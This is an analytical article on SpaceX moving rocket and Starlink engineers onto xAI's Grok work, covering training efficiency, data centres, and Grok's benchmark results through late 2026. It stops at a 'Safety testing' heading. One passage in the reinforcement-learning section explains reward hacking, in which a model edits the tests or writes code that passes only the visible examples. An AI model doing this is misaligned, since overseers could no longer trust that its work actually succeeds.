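LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman criticised xAI on a podcast. Fortune published his remarks on 24 June, four days before Musk's post, in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hoffman said "SpaceX isn't an AI company" and called xAI "a complete train wreck" that was on its third restart. He saw the Cursor purchase as an attempt to use SpaceX's high share price to "buy your way into relevance". He also compared SpaceX's data-centre rental business to CoreWeave, which leases AI computing capacity, but at a premium price.

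Hoffman has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sits on the board of Microsoft, another large investor in OpenAI. Lichtenberg acknowledged this vested interest. The article included no response from Musk or SpaceX, but SpaceX had already given investors a much more flattering view of Grok in its prospectus, and Musk had conceded in March that xAI needed rebuilding. Hoffman attributed the "train wreck" description to Musk, whose published criticism of xAI was milder.

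Hoffman was right that the founders had gone, and paying for Cursor in newly listed shares fit the strategy he described. But his claim that SpaceX isn't an AI company goes too far. SpaceX had just trained its own foundation model, V9, which it would have had no reason to do if it only bought AI businesses or rented out computers.

He also said that Cursor seemed to be "fading over the horizon". A million daily users is a lot for a fading product, but that figure doesn't show whether usage was growing or shrinking. Claude Code and Codex had been gaining on Cursor since the start of the year, so SpaceX may have paid $60 billion for a company that was starting to lose to the same two rivals as Grok.

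## What can satellite and rocket engineers do for a language model?

Engineers from Starlink and Starship can do much of the work that supports a language model, because a lot of it is keeping large, failure-prone computer systems running. They are less useful for deciding what kind of model to train. Musk hasn't said which jobs his dozens of engineers took on, but we can compare what each stage of the work requires with what such engineers already know.

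### Data pipelines

Matt Monson moved from Starlink software to running xAI's data, and his experience is probably relevant to the new job. A language model's data pipeline gathers text and code, removes duplicates and junk, splits the rest into tokens and delivers them to the chips on time. Starlink's programmers presumably do similar work with measurements from thousands of satellites, handling records that arrive late, twice or damaged.

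Experience with satellites is little help in judging which training data make a better model. A filter that removes badly written web pages may also remove the forum threads where programmers explain how they fixed a bug. Researchers usually settle such questions by training small models on different mixtures of data and comparing the results, and people who have done this for years need fewer attempts.

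The engineers can also write data themselves. An antenna designer can write a hard problem about antennas and spot an answer that sounds right but isn't. xAI's human data team needs this sort of work from its experts.

### Networks between the chips

During training, groups of chips work on different passages at the same time. They have to combine their corrections to the parameters before any can begin the next step, so the slowest chip or connection delays all the others.

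xAI ran into this problem in Memphis. It had planned to train its best models on three data-centre campuses working as one cluster, according to Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*. But Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two sites and had ageing network equipment. It also held several generations of Nvidia chips, while the other two mostly had the newer Blackwell type, so fast chips would have spent their time waiting for slow ones. SpaceX gave up and rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

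Light crosses ten miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, but that is a long time for chips that exchange results many times in each step. Old switches add more delay.

Starlink's engineers know a lot about congestion and routing traffic around broken links. But Starlink can lose a packet and resend it without the customer noticing, while in a training run thousands of chips may sit idle until the missing packet arrives. A good network engineer could probably learn the difference in a few months. Better software couldn't fix some of the trouble in Memphis, though, because it came from the location of the buildings and the age of the chips.

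### Recovering from faults

Large GPU clusters fail often. Meta reported in 2024 that its training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every half hour.

The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters from which the run can restart. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each crash. The best interval is roughly the square root of twice the saving time multiplied by the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute and failures come every 30 minutes on average, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 30), or nearly eight minutes. Even then, saving and repeating lost work take up about a quarter of the time, not counting the restarts. If saving takes only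 ten seconds, the best interval is shorter and the loss falls to about a tenth of the time.

Rocket and satellite engineers should be most useful here. The software on Starship's booster has to detect a failing engine and shut it down before it damages nearby engines. Starlink has to keep working when individual satellites fail. People who build such systems spend much of their time reading logs to find out what broke first.

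Some faults in training are less familiar to satellite and rocket engineers. A chip can return wrong numbers without crashing. The penalty for wrong predictions can also jump suddenly, and the cause may be a bad chip, a strange batch of text, or an algorithm that changes the parameters too much at each step. An engineer may therefore look for a broken part when there isn't one.

### Training software

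Musk said in May that SpaceX had almost finished the first version of its own training software, written mostly in the programming language C. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reported that the software was meant for a cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and would train Grok 5. Most AI developers use frameworks based on Python, which is much more convenient than C. With Google's JAX, for example, a researcher writes out the mathematics and the software turns it into instructions for the chips.

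A C programmer decides where each number sits in memory and when each chip sends its results. Flight software requires similar care because it has to respond within a fixed time on whatever computer is aboard. This may be the AI job closest to what a SpaceX programmer already does. But it isn't public who wrote the new software. Musk was already calling xAI's work SpaceX's, so "in-house" doesn't mean that people from Starlink wrote it.

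The software relies heavily on pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers among groups of chips like stations on an assembly line. Stations stand idle while the line fills and empties. In a simple version with p stations and m batches of text, the idle share is (p − 1) / (m + p − 1). With 16 stations and 64 batches, it is 15/79, or 19 per cent. Programmers can reduce the idle share by using more batches or giving the idle chips other work, but both complicate the schedule.

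In *xAI and 10X Training* (2026), Tom Costello of Ceramic, a company that makes training software, described how to write this kind of program. He advised programmers to drop the general frameworks, fix the memory layout in advance and schedule every network transfer so that the chips can keep computing during it. He estimated that most of these changes gain 5 or 10 per cent each, but warned that they make the software harder to modify for experiments. Costello was advertising his own product, but this warning doesn't help sell it. The problem matters a lot for a laboratory that is behind, because researchers with a new idea have to wait if only a few C programmers can change the training software.

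### Model FLOPs utilisation

Engineers measure much of this work with a single number, model FLOPs utilisation. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform. The number is the rate of useful operations divided by the rate the chips could reach in theory:

utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak operations per second per chip)

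The six is approximate. It comes from about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four more when the algorithm works out the correction. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The count also excludes work that the chips repeat to save memory.

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and the laboratory has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed the cluster would perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At 10 per cent utilisation it performs 10¹⁹, so the run takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At 40 per cent it takes 29 days. The laboratory would need 400,000 chips to finish in 29 days at 10 per cent utilisation.

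In April, Michael Nicolls called xAI's training performance, then around 11 per cent, "embarrassingly low". The Information reported the figure in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, citing a person who had seen the internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm called the figure appallingly low but admitted that most laboratories struggled to get past 40 per cent.

The figure could be low even with every GPU running, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Some headlines implied something different, such as Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, which makes it sound as though nine chips in ten were switched off.

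Wccftech put Meta and Google at 43 to 46 per cent but didn't date the numbers, which match figures the two companies published years earlier. The table shows those figures next to xAI's.

| Training run or fleet | Date of figure | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 | 46% |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 2024 | Up to 16,384 | 38–43% |
| xAI | April 2026 | About 500,000 in total | About 11% |
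| Ceramic's test model | May 2026 | 8 | More than 80% |

This comparison is rough. Google and Meta measured single training runs on far fewer chips, and Ceramic used only eight, so it avoided nearly all the problems of a large network. xAI's figure may cover all its GPUs, including quiet periods while researchers studied results and planned their next steps. If so, a fair comparison would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

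If the 11 per cent does apply to all 500,000 chips, raising it to 40 per cent would be worth as much as buying another 1.3 million chips. A few dozen good engineers could pay for themselves many times over by achieving even part of that. This is the best argument for the reassignment, and the engineers wouldn't need to know how to design a language model.

xAI was aiming for 50 per cent, according to Wccftech, which would make training about four and a half times as fast. Musk went further and said that the C software could be more than ten times as fast as JAX on large runs. If JAX was giving xAI 11 per cent, even perfect software could only be about nine times as fast. gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, a machine-written summary, attributed a figure below 10 per cent to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which would just about allow a tenfold gain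 on chips that never waited for anything. Musk may have been assuming that JAX would do worse on a larger cluster, or that the new software would use less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. His figure was for a potential improvement, in any case.

People can also improve a measure without improving the work. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short blog post, reports, citing The Information, that some xAI teams reran finished tests to make their chips look busier. Musk was still concerned about waste in November, when he told engineers that "wasting GPUs" could get them fired, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

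### Designing the model

Before pre-training begins, researchers test design choices on small models, such as how quickly the algorithm should change the parameters, and estimate how the design will work on a large one. The estimates can be wrong, and a mistake may waste weeks of computing time on the whole cluster.

Starship's engineers also learn from expensive tests, but a rocket's failure is usually obvious. A poor choice in pre-training may produce a model that works but is a bit worse than the same chips could have produced, which is hard to notice with no better model to compare it to. Recognising such mistakes early takes experience of many training runs. xAI's pre-training team had shrunk to a handful of people by May, and Starlink's engineers couldn't replace the people it had lost.

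### Reinforcement learning and evaluation

Reinforcement learning is a better fit. Its tasks and tests resemble what aerospace engineers build when they connect flight software to a simulated rocket, introduce faults and check how the software responds. It also involves running many thousands of attempts at once, which is ordinary work for people who write large distributed systems. Musk planned to follow the training software with a version in C for running finished models, so that reinforcement learning could use the same block of chips at high speed.

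A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests, or to write code that handles only the examples it can see. Researchers call this reward hacking. A test engineer will be good at finding such loopholes afterwards, but the problem doesn't normally arise in flight software, and designing rewards that are hard to exploit is a specialised skill.

SpaceX's engineers could help evaluate Grok because they are demanding users. They know whether a proposed repair would pass a design review, which a multiple-choice test can't measure. They would need some help with the statistics. On a test of 500 questions where a model gets about half right, chance alone produces a typical error of about two percentage points, so a new version that scores three points higher may be no better. Developers also have to check that the test questions weren't in the training data, because the model may have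 memorised the answers to any that were.

### Serving users

Once a model is finished, xAI has to run it for millions of people. Starlink's engineers already run a paid service, so they have experience with sudden demand, gradual software updates and failures in the middle of the night. They would need to learn how to fit many conversations onto each GPU without running out of memory or making people wait. That problem is fairly well understood, and an experienced team could pick it up quickly.

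### Would newcomers speed the work up?

Outsiders could help with most of the weaknesses xAI was known to have in the spring. Its chips lost time waiting for each other, its sites didn't work well together, and its data were reportedly poor. Newcomers may also question habits that the old team has stopped noticing.

But according to Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which ran badly late. Newcomers have to learn the system from people who were already too busy. The need for communication also grows, from 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other in a team of ten to 190 in a team of 20.

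Brooks admitted that his law was a gross simplification, and it applies unevenly to xAI. Twenty newcomers can look for faults in different parts of a cluster without getting in each other's way. Choosing the size of a model can't be divided up like that, and a pre-training team of five would spend much of its week explaining things to twenty newcomers. Part-time help makes the problem worse, because someone who works on AI for half the week needs as much teaching as someone who works on it full time. But some of the newcomers were filling gaps, which is easier to justify than enlarging a team that already had enough people.

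SpaceX's way of managing projects may not suit research either. SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026) reported in February that xAI's remaining engineers saw the rigid milestones of Starship and Starlink replacing exploratory work. Milestones are useful when people know roughly what the finished product looks like, but a researcher who expects most ideas to fail can't promise when one will work. The account is anonymous and gives no example of a project that suffered.

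### What happened in the data centres

SpaceX's data centres are a better-documented case of the same idea. On 4 August, during SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, Musk called data centres a "trivial problem" compared with rockets. He likened the company's advantage to "the New York Yankees going in and playing a Little League team" (Sataua, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*). He said data centres took only "a small amount" of SpaceX's expertise.

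By then Musk had changed the leadership, after what The Information described as civil engineering concerns. In late June Wesley Salandro, who had run production of SpaceX's Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft, replaced Dan Rowland as head of the data-centre team. Rowland had worked on Tesla's Dojo supercomputer. SpaceX then asked rocket and Starlink engineers in Texas and Florida to volunteer for six to eight weeks. More than 1,300 did, and by September more than 300 had joined. These numbers come from *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, 杨's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

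Three hundred engineers is at least three times what "dozens" can reasonably mean, and the volunteers made up nearly 6 per cent of SpaceX's workforce. That was a lot of people for a trivial problem. The rotations were also short enough that if a newcomer needs two weeks to learn his way around, he spends a quarter to a third of his stay doing so.

xAI had built its data centres very quickly, with plumbers, electricians and network installers working in the same space at once. The Information's *xAI’s Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs* reported SpaceX's claim that the first two chip clusters at its second site had cost about a quarter of the industry's usual price. The savings had consequences. The first two data centres opened with so little backup equipment that one fault could stop a whole cluster, 杨 wrote, and power cuts in the early days cost researchers hours of work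 and some of their training progress. Staff had also been free to choose their own equipment, so the parts didn't match.

The new team is adding backup power and cooling, relying less on temporary equipment and testing each site more thoroughly before it opens. It has also added managers and limited what staff can buy. These changes may slow the expansion, according to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. They also seem to conflict with "The Algorithm", SpaceX's engineering method, which calls for deleting parts and processes. A spare generator can look unnecessary under that method because it is needed only when the power fails.

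The power failed on 3 September when construction work affected a transmission line in Memphis, and Grok was down for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes a month, so the outage would have used up almost five months of permitted downtime. Salandro had been in charge for only about ten weeks and had inherited the buildings, so the outage is poor evidence against him, though it does support his case for more backup.

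With the change, the team also lost people who knew the old systems. Jake Palmer, head of physical infrastructure since April, left within weeks of Salandro's arrival, as did the heads of data-centre security, purchasing and finance. Another engineer went to OpenAI, and someone who had helped design the data centres is now at Anthropic. Brooks's law assumes that experienced staff are there to teach the newcomers, but some of those staff had left.

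On this evidence, the rocket engineers were a sensible choice for the job, and Musk was wrong about how easy it was. They brought useful but time-consuming habits, such as testing before use and asking what happens when a part fails. Nobody has published reliability figures from before and after the change, so it is too early to say how well the redesign works.

Slower building will make Musk's targets harder to reach. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity at the end of June and expected more than two by the end of the year. On the August call, Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, or about 15 allowing for delays. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) put the computing target at 10 gigawatts by the same date, which is still about seven times what SpaceX had in June.

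Data centres are also an easier test for these engineers than language models would be. Other companies have run reliable data centres for decades, so a newcomer can learn what makes a good one, whereas the leading AI laboratories don't publish full instructions for training their best models. If 300 engineers needed months to improve the data centres, a few dozen were unlikely to transform Grok's research in a few weeks.

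### Training Grok on SpaceX's own work

SpaceX's engineers can contribute to Grok through their documents, without changing jobs. On 21 July Musk wrote that supplemental training for a model with about two trillion parameters would include "world-class engineering data" from SpaceX. He excluded material covered by US arms export rules, according to IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026).

These rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, restrict the sharing of technical information about rockets and other military or space hardware. IT之家 guessed that they would keep out details of SpaceX's engines and guidance systems but allow material on manufacturing, materials science and Starlink's hardware. Musk gave no such list. If the guess is right, Grok will learn more from Starlink's files than from Starship's.

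In August Musk described a much broader plan. He told a company meeting that Grok would learn from the "sum total" of SpaceX's information, including its employees' work. He said the employees would "effectively be the parents of the AI", which would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs". Taken literally, the sum total would include the rocket data he had ruled out three weeks earlier, so he was probably exaggerating.

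The plan makes some technical sense. Most of what engineers write at work never reaches the internet, including failed designs, test reports and arguments about why a part cracked. A model trained on a complete record of a difficult repair may get better at repairs, much as Cursor's data were supposed to improve Grok's programming. The knowledge would also stay in the model after an engineer finished a six-week rotation or left for another company.

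SpaceX doesn't have an enormous amount of this text, though. If each of its 22,621 employees wrote 2,000 words every working day for ten years, they would produce about 110 billion words. Even that generous guess is a small fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. The text suits supplemental training, where a smaller amount of specialised text can make a difference. The word "beliefs" is a stretch, because training on engineers' documents makes a model more likely to write what those engineers would write, and a test report contains few of anyone's beliefs.

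Musk left out many details of how this would work. SpaceX hasn't published a full explanation of which information it will use or how it will handle employees' data, and it didn't immediately respond to Hong's questions. "Work and contributions" could mean only finished code and drawings, or also private messages and drafts. It is unclear whether employees can refuse, whether anyone will remove names and personal details, or what happens to former employees' work. Employers usually own what their staff produce at work, so SpaceX may not need permission for most of it, even though an engineer who wrote a frank message about a colleague's mistake didn't expect it to be used to train a chatbot.

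SpaceX would also have to make sure that a competitor couldn't get a manufacturing method by asking Grok for it. Grok is available to the public, and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially text that appeared many times.

Employees may object to their work being used to train AI, as some did at Meta. In April, Meta began recording employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and taking screenshots, to teach AI agents how people use computers. It said that safeguards were in place and that it wouldn't use the data in performance reviews, but about 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta's recording was more intrusive than collecting engineering documents, though its staff at least knew what the company was collecting.

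SpaceX posted the video of Musk's meeting on 11 August, and Grok 4.6 came out the next day. IT之家 had expected Grok 4.6 to be the two-trillion-parameter model from Musk's July post. If it was, then when employees heard that they were going to be Grok's parents, it may already have included work by some of them.

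## Did Grok improve after the move?

Grok improved a great deal in the summer of 2026, but much of the work behind the biggest gain was finished before Musk wrote about the engineers. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that gives competing models the same tests, scored Grok 4.3, from April, at 38 on its Intelligence Index. Grok 4.5 reached 56 in July, and Grok 4.6 reached 61 in August, when the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was at 63.

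### Was Grok 4.5 as good as Claude Opus?

On 28 June Musk said that Grok 4.5 was close to Opus and perhaps better. By its release on 8 July he was calling it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". An internal memo compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. xAI and Cursor had delayed the launch by a few days to make the model more efficient.

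Musk claimed to have matched Anthropic's second-best model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that Opus had been the company's top family "until recently", and Anthropic now had a stronger one, Fable.

xAI published the scores in a launch post, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), and in a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. The first six rows of the table give the percentage of tasks each model completed. The last is a rating like those used in chess, which Artificial Analysis works out from comparisons between two models' answers to the same office task.

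| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0 (fixing existing software) | 62.0 | 55.8 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (updated version) | 53.0 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs across several files) | 64.7 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 80.4 |
| APEX-SWE (connecting systems, diagnosing failures) | 51.2 | 47.3 | 40.8 | 54.8 |
| SWE-Marathon (jobs lasting hours) | 29.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
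| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 83.3 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1,535 | 1,600 | 1,493 | 1,760 |

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports scores on ten public coding tests. Grok beat Opus 4.8 on seven of them, once by a tenth of a point, and beat Fable 5 on two of the eight that list a Fable score. "Opus-class" is a fair description of these results, though xAI chose which tests to publish.

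Grok's lead over Opus looks much weaker on newer versions of the same tests. On DeepSWE, Grok went from six points ahead to six behind. In the older version, each model used its own developer's coding software, while in the newer one they all used the same simple program. Grok's software, Grok Build, may therefore have accounted for some of its earlier advantage, though the test itself had also changed.

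The other two reversals are in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August. In July xAI had written that Grok 4.5 beat every other leading model on SWE-Marathon. On version 1.1 of the test, Grok 4.5 still completed about 29 per cent of the tasks, but Opus 4.8 now completed 49 per cent and Fable 5 45 per cent. Such a large rise for models that hadn't changed suggests that something about the earlier test had lowered their scores. The previous version of Terminal-Bench had become too easy to separate the best models. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, Grok 4.5 scored 15.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 21.1. On APEX-SWE, however, Grok's lead grew to almost ten points.

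The July card also appears to contain a copying error. It lists the same scores, 40.7 per cent for Opus and 38.4 per cent for Grok, on two unrelated tests, one of web research and one of predictions from databases. In August xAI reported scores of about 85 per cent for both models on the web research test.

Musk's claim about efficiency has better support. Grok 4.5 used an average of 15,954 output tokens per SWE-Bench Pro task, compared with 67,020 for Opus 4.8. At the advertised speed of 80 tokens a second, Grok's output for each task would take a little over three minutes and cost a customer about ten cents. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reported an independent measurement of about 90 tokens a second.

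Outside opinion was mostly favourable. In Osmani's *Notes on Grok 4.5*, a developer who had been sceptical of earlier Grok launches called the comparison with Opus "directionally fair" and said the jump in ability was real.

### A new model every month

Musk had also promised models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. Taken literally, that means new pre-training for each release. xAI kept to the monthly schedule for three months, but only two of the three releases used a new base model.

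| Month | Release | Foundation model | New or update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Grok 4.5, on the 8th | V9, 1.5 trillion parameters | Newly pre-trained, by late May |
| August | Grok 4.6, on the 12th | Same 1.5-trillion family | Update |
| September | Grok 4.7, on the 21st | Larger, announced at 2.1 trillion | New foundation model |
| October | No new main model | – | – |
| November | None; Grok 4.8 in testing | – | – |
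| December, to the 7th | None; Grok 4.8 still in testing | – | – |

xAI had finished pre-training V9 a month before Musk made the promise, so Grok 4.7 is the only new foundation model it has released that could count as keeping it. Even that is slightly uncertain. Cursor, in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, called it "a new, larger base model", which most naturally means a fresh start, but developers can also build a larger model by expanding a trained one. xAI also released a voice model in October, which is a separate product.

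Grok 4.6 was an update to Grok 4.5. xAI described it as an extension of that model, and both had the same January 2026 cutoff for pre-training data. Grok 4.6's supplemental training was longer and included data from as late as June.

The 4.6 card also helps show when Grok might have started learning from SpaceX's own documents. In July Musk planned to use them in a model of about two trillion parameters, which fits Grok 4.7 well but not Grok 4.6. xAI did add "high-quality engineering corpora" to Grok 4.6, but didn't say where they came from.

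Monthly pre-training was possible in principle, because a developer can train several models at once and release them one at a time, even if each takes many months. In April Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article from early December. But parallel training divides the chips between the models, and each model still needs people to finish and test it.

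Grok 5, the model meant to put xAI ahead of its competitors, is far behind schedule. Musk said in late 2025 that it would be the world's smartest AI on every measure, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. On 10 November 2026, Musk thought it might need another two or three months, which would make it most of a year late.

### How far behind is Grok now?

The gap was very wide in April. On the office-work ratings that xAI published in July, Grok 4.3 had 1,085 points and Opus 4.8 had 1,600. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model that is *d* points behind should win a share of comparisons equal to

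1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Grok 4.3 was 515 points behind, so graders would have preferred its work about 5 per cent of the time. Grok 4.5 was 65 points behind, which raises that share to 41 per cent. That is a large improvement for one release, although xAI made Grok 4.5 specifically for programming and office work.

August was probably the high point. Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and two points behind Opus 5. Artificial Analysis put its price at $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Grok was weaker on very long programming jobs than its overall score suggests, completing 32 per cent of the tasks on SWE-Marathon while Opus 5 completed 50 per cent.

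Before Grok 4.7 came out, Musk said it would surpass all existing models. He had also promised it within ten days, or by about 12 September, as The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported, and it arrived nine days after that. Cursor published these results:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (programming) | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
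| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) | 71.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line work) | 37.6 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (long office projects) | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

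Grok 4.7 beat its predecessor on all seven tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on five and Fable 5.1 on three. That is a good result, but not what Musk had promised. The 20-point gap to Fable on Terminal-Bench should worry xAI most, because Cursor was selling Grok 4.7 as a model for long-running work.

The choice of rivals also makes Grok look a little better. Cursor left OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the main table. It appears only in a separate result for office work, where it scored 1,542, Grok scored 1,695 and Fable 5.1 scored 1,735. Grok 4.6 scored 1,605, far below the 1,753 the same model scored in August. These ratings depend on the other models in the comparison and on how the tester sets the scale, so scores from different months shouldn't be compared directly.

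All of those rivals now have successors. A proper ranking of Grok 4.7, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 would need scores from one independent scale, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index or the current version of the Artificial Analysis index. Grok 4.6's score of 61 can't be compared with current scores because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index.

When someone asked Musk on 10 November whether Grok 4.8, which xAI hasn't yet released, could beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5, he said it couldn't and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, despite his strong interest in saying otherwise. If Grok 4.8 is worse than Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 almost certainly is too. The gap has therefore widened since August, though it is probably still much smaller than in April.

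Grok's better scores didn't immediately make it more popular. On the day Grok 4.5 came out, PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) cited data showing that the Grok app's average daily users had fallen 28 per cent since April, which supports the June reports that Grok was losing users. The new model couldn't have won those users back at first, because xAI launched both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 for programmers and businesses and left the consumer apps and X for later.

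### What caused the improvement?

The largest measured jump, 18 points on the Intelligence Index, came between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Engineers who arrived in June were too late to work on V9, and even those who arrived in spring probably had little influence on it. Its pre-training data end in January, before SpaceX bought the company. Matt Monson's team may have filtered those data later, but the main decisions about V9's size and design were probably made before then.

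The engineers who arrived in the spring could still have helped by making the chips work more efficiently. In April, Nicolls had allowed two months for this, and xAI finished V9 within that time. If his team raised efficiency quickly, V9 could have received more training in its last weeks. This is hard to check without knowing when V9's training run began or how the efficiency changed.

xAI still had work to do on V9 after the initial training finished. In a post copied by Backlist's *Grok foundation model V9-Medium (1.5T) has finished training*, Musk wrote that xAI was already fine-tuning the model, would add more Cursor data and would start reinforcement learning within days. The release was still about six weeks away, and the dozens of engineers could have helped at any point in that time.

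The SpaceX and Starlink engineers seem most likely to have helped with reinforcement learning. A simple system waits for every attempt at a task to finish before it adjusts the model, which wastes a lot of time if some attempts take minutes and others take hours. xAI used an asynchronous system, which keeps adjusting the model while the slow attempts continue. But a long attempt may start with one version of the model and finish when a later one is already being trained, so the feedback is slightly out of date. Deciding how much outdated feedback the training can tolerate is a research problem, but keeping tens of thousands of GPUs busy is closer to what Starlink's programmers know.

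The larger foundation model, Cursor's data and engineers, Nvidia's GB300 chips and the expanded reinforcement learning all came at the same time as the move, and any of them could raise a model's coding scores. Cursor's data are an especially obvious explanation because they record the kind of work on which Grok improved so much, and Handy AI put the amount at trillions of tokens.

Grok 4.6 used the same foundation model family as Grok 4.5, so its five-point gain must have come from later training or from the software around the model. According to 9to5Mac, xAI credited a longer supplemental run, better engineering data and more reinforcement learning. The model card also lists an improved optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. People from SpaceX could have worked on the data and the reinforcement learning, but improving an optimiser is normally a job for AI researchers.

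xAI also used Grok to help develop Grok 4.6. Grok 4.5 wrote example solutions for its training, and other models screened out the bad ones. xAI then gave an early version of Grok 4.6 five hours to speed up the software that runs Grok's chat service. The model tried 297 changes and submitted seven sets of code, three of which xAI now uses. Together they sped up prompt reading by 3.1 per cent and answer writing by 1.5 per cent. The gains were small, but xAI might otherwise have given this kind of work to a borrowed engineer.

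In December, Musk said that engineers who used to work on Starlink and Starship software had helped rewrite, in C and C++, xAI's software for training, reinforcement learning and running models, according to 凤凰网. He said the work had taken about six to eight months. If it ended around then, it began between April and June, which fits the period when SpaceX's people were arriving. In May he had said that the first version of the training software was nearly ready, so the rest evidently took much longer.

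Musk expects new models to benefit from the rewrite gradually. This suggests that the rewrite, the SpaceX engineers' biggest known contribution, did little for Grok 4.5 and will have most of its effect later. Grok's summer scores are therefore a poor measure of whether moving the engineers was a good idea, since even excellent work might not have improved any benchmark by September.

The pattern of Grok's strengths is only weak evidence that the reassigned engineers helped. Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 by almost eight points in electrical engineering, as one might expect if satellite engineers had written training problems and corrected the answers. But it also scored nearly three times as high as Fable on legal work, and nobody has suggested that SpaceX reassigned lawyers to Grok. Electrical engineering may be another area where xAI trained hard.

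### How xAI could separate the causes

The cleanest test would be an ablation, which means repeating parts of the training with one thing changed. xAI could take V9 from before it was trained on the Cursor data, give it the same reinforcement learning and measure how much worse it is at programming. Doing this at full size would take a lot of computing time, but smaller models would give a reasonable estimate.

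The software rewrite is easier to judge. xAI could train a small model twice on the same chips, once with the old software and once with the new, then compare the training times and check that the results matched. That might take only a few hours. xAI would also have to repeat the comparison on a large cluster, because Musk's claims about the C software are about very large training runs.

xAI would need dates and work records to judge how much the engineers contributed. If, for example, efficiency rose from 11 to 25 per cent and most of the increase followed repairs by Starlink programmers, they would deserve much of the credit for the extra training. They would deserve less if efficiency rose before they arrived, or just as fast in teams they never joined. Neither xAI nor SpaceX has published this information for Grok 4.5 or 4.6.

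Comparing Grok with Cursor's models could also help. Composer 2.5 came from the same data and staff but was built on a different foundation model. If Composer improved about as much as Grok on the same tests, Cursor's methods would explain Grok's gains better than the Starlink engineers' work would. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker foundation model often has more room to improve.

Every leading developer released better models in 2026, and xAI would probably have improved Grok somewhat without any reorganisation. The best way to judge the move is to compare Grok with how good it would have been without the SpaceX engineers, and its April score is only a rough estimate of that.

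### Safety testing

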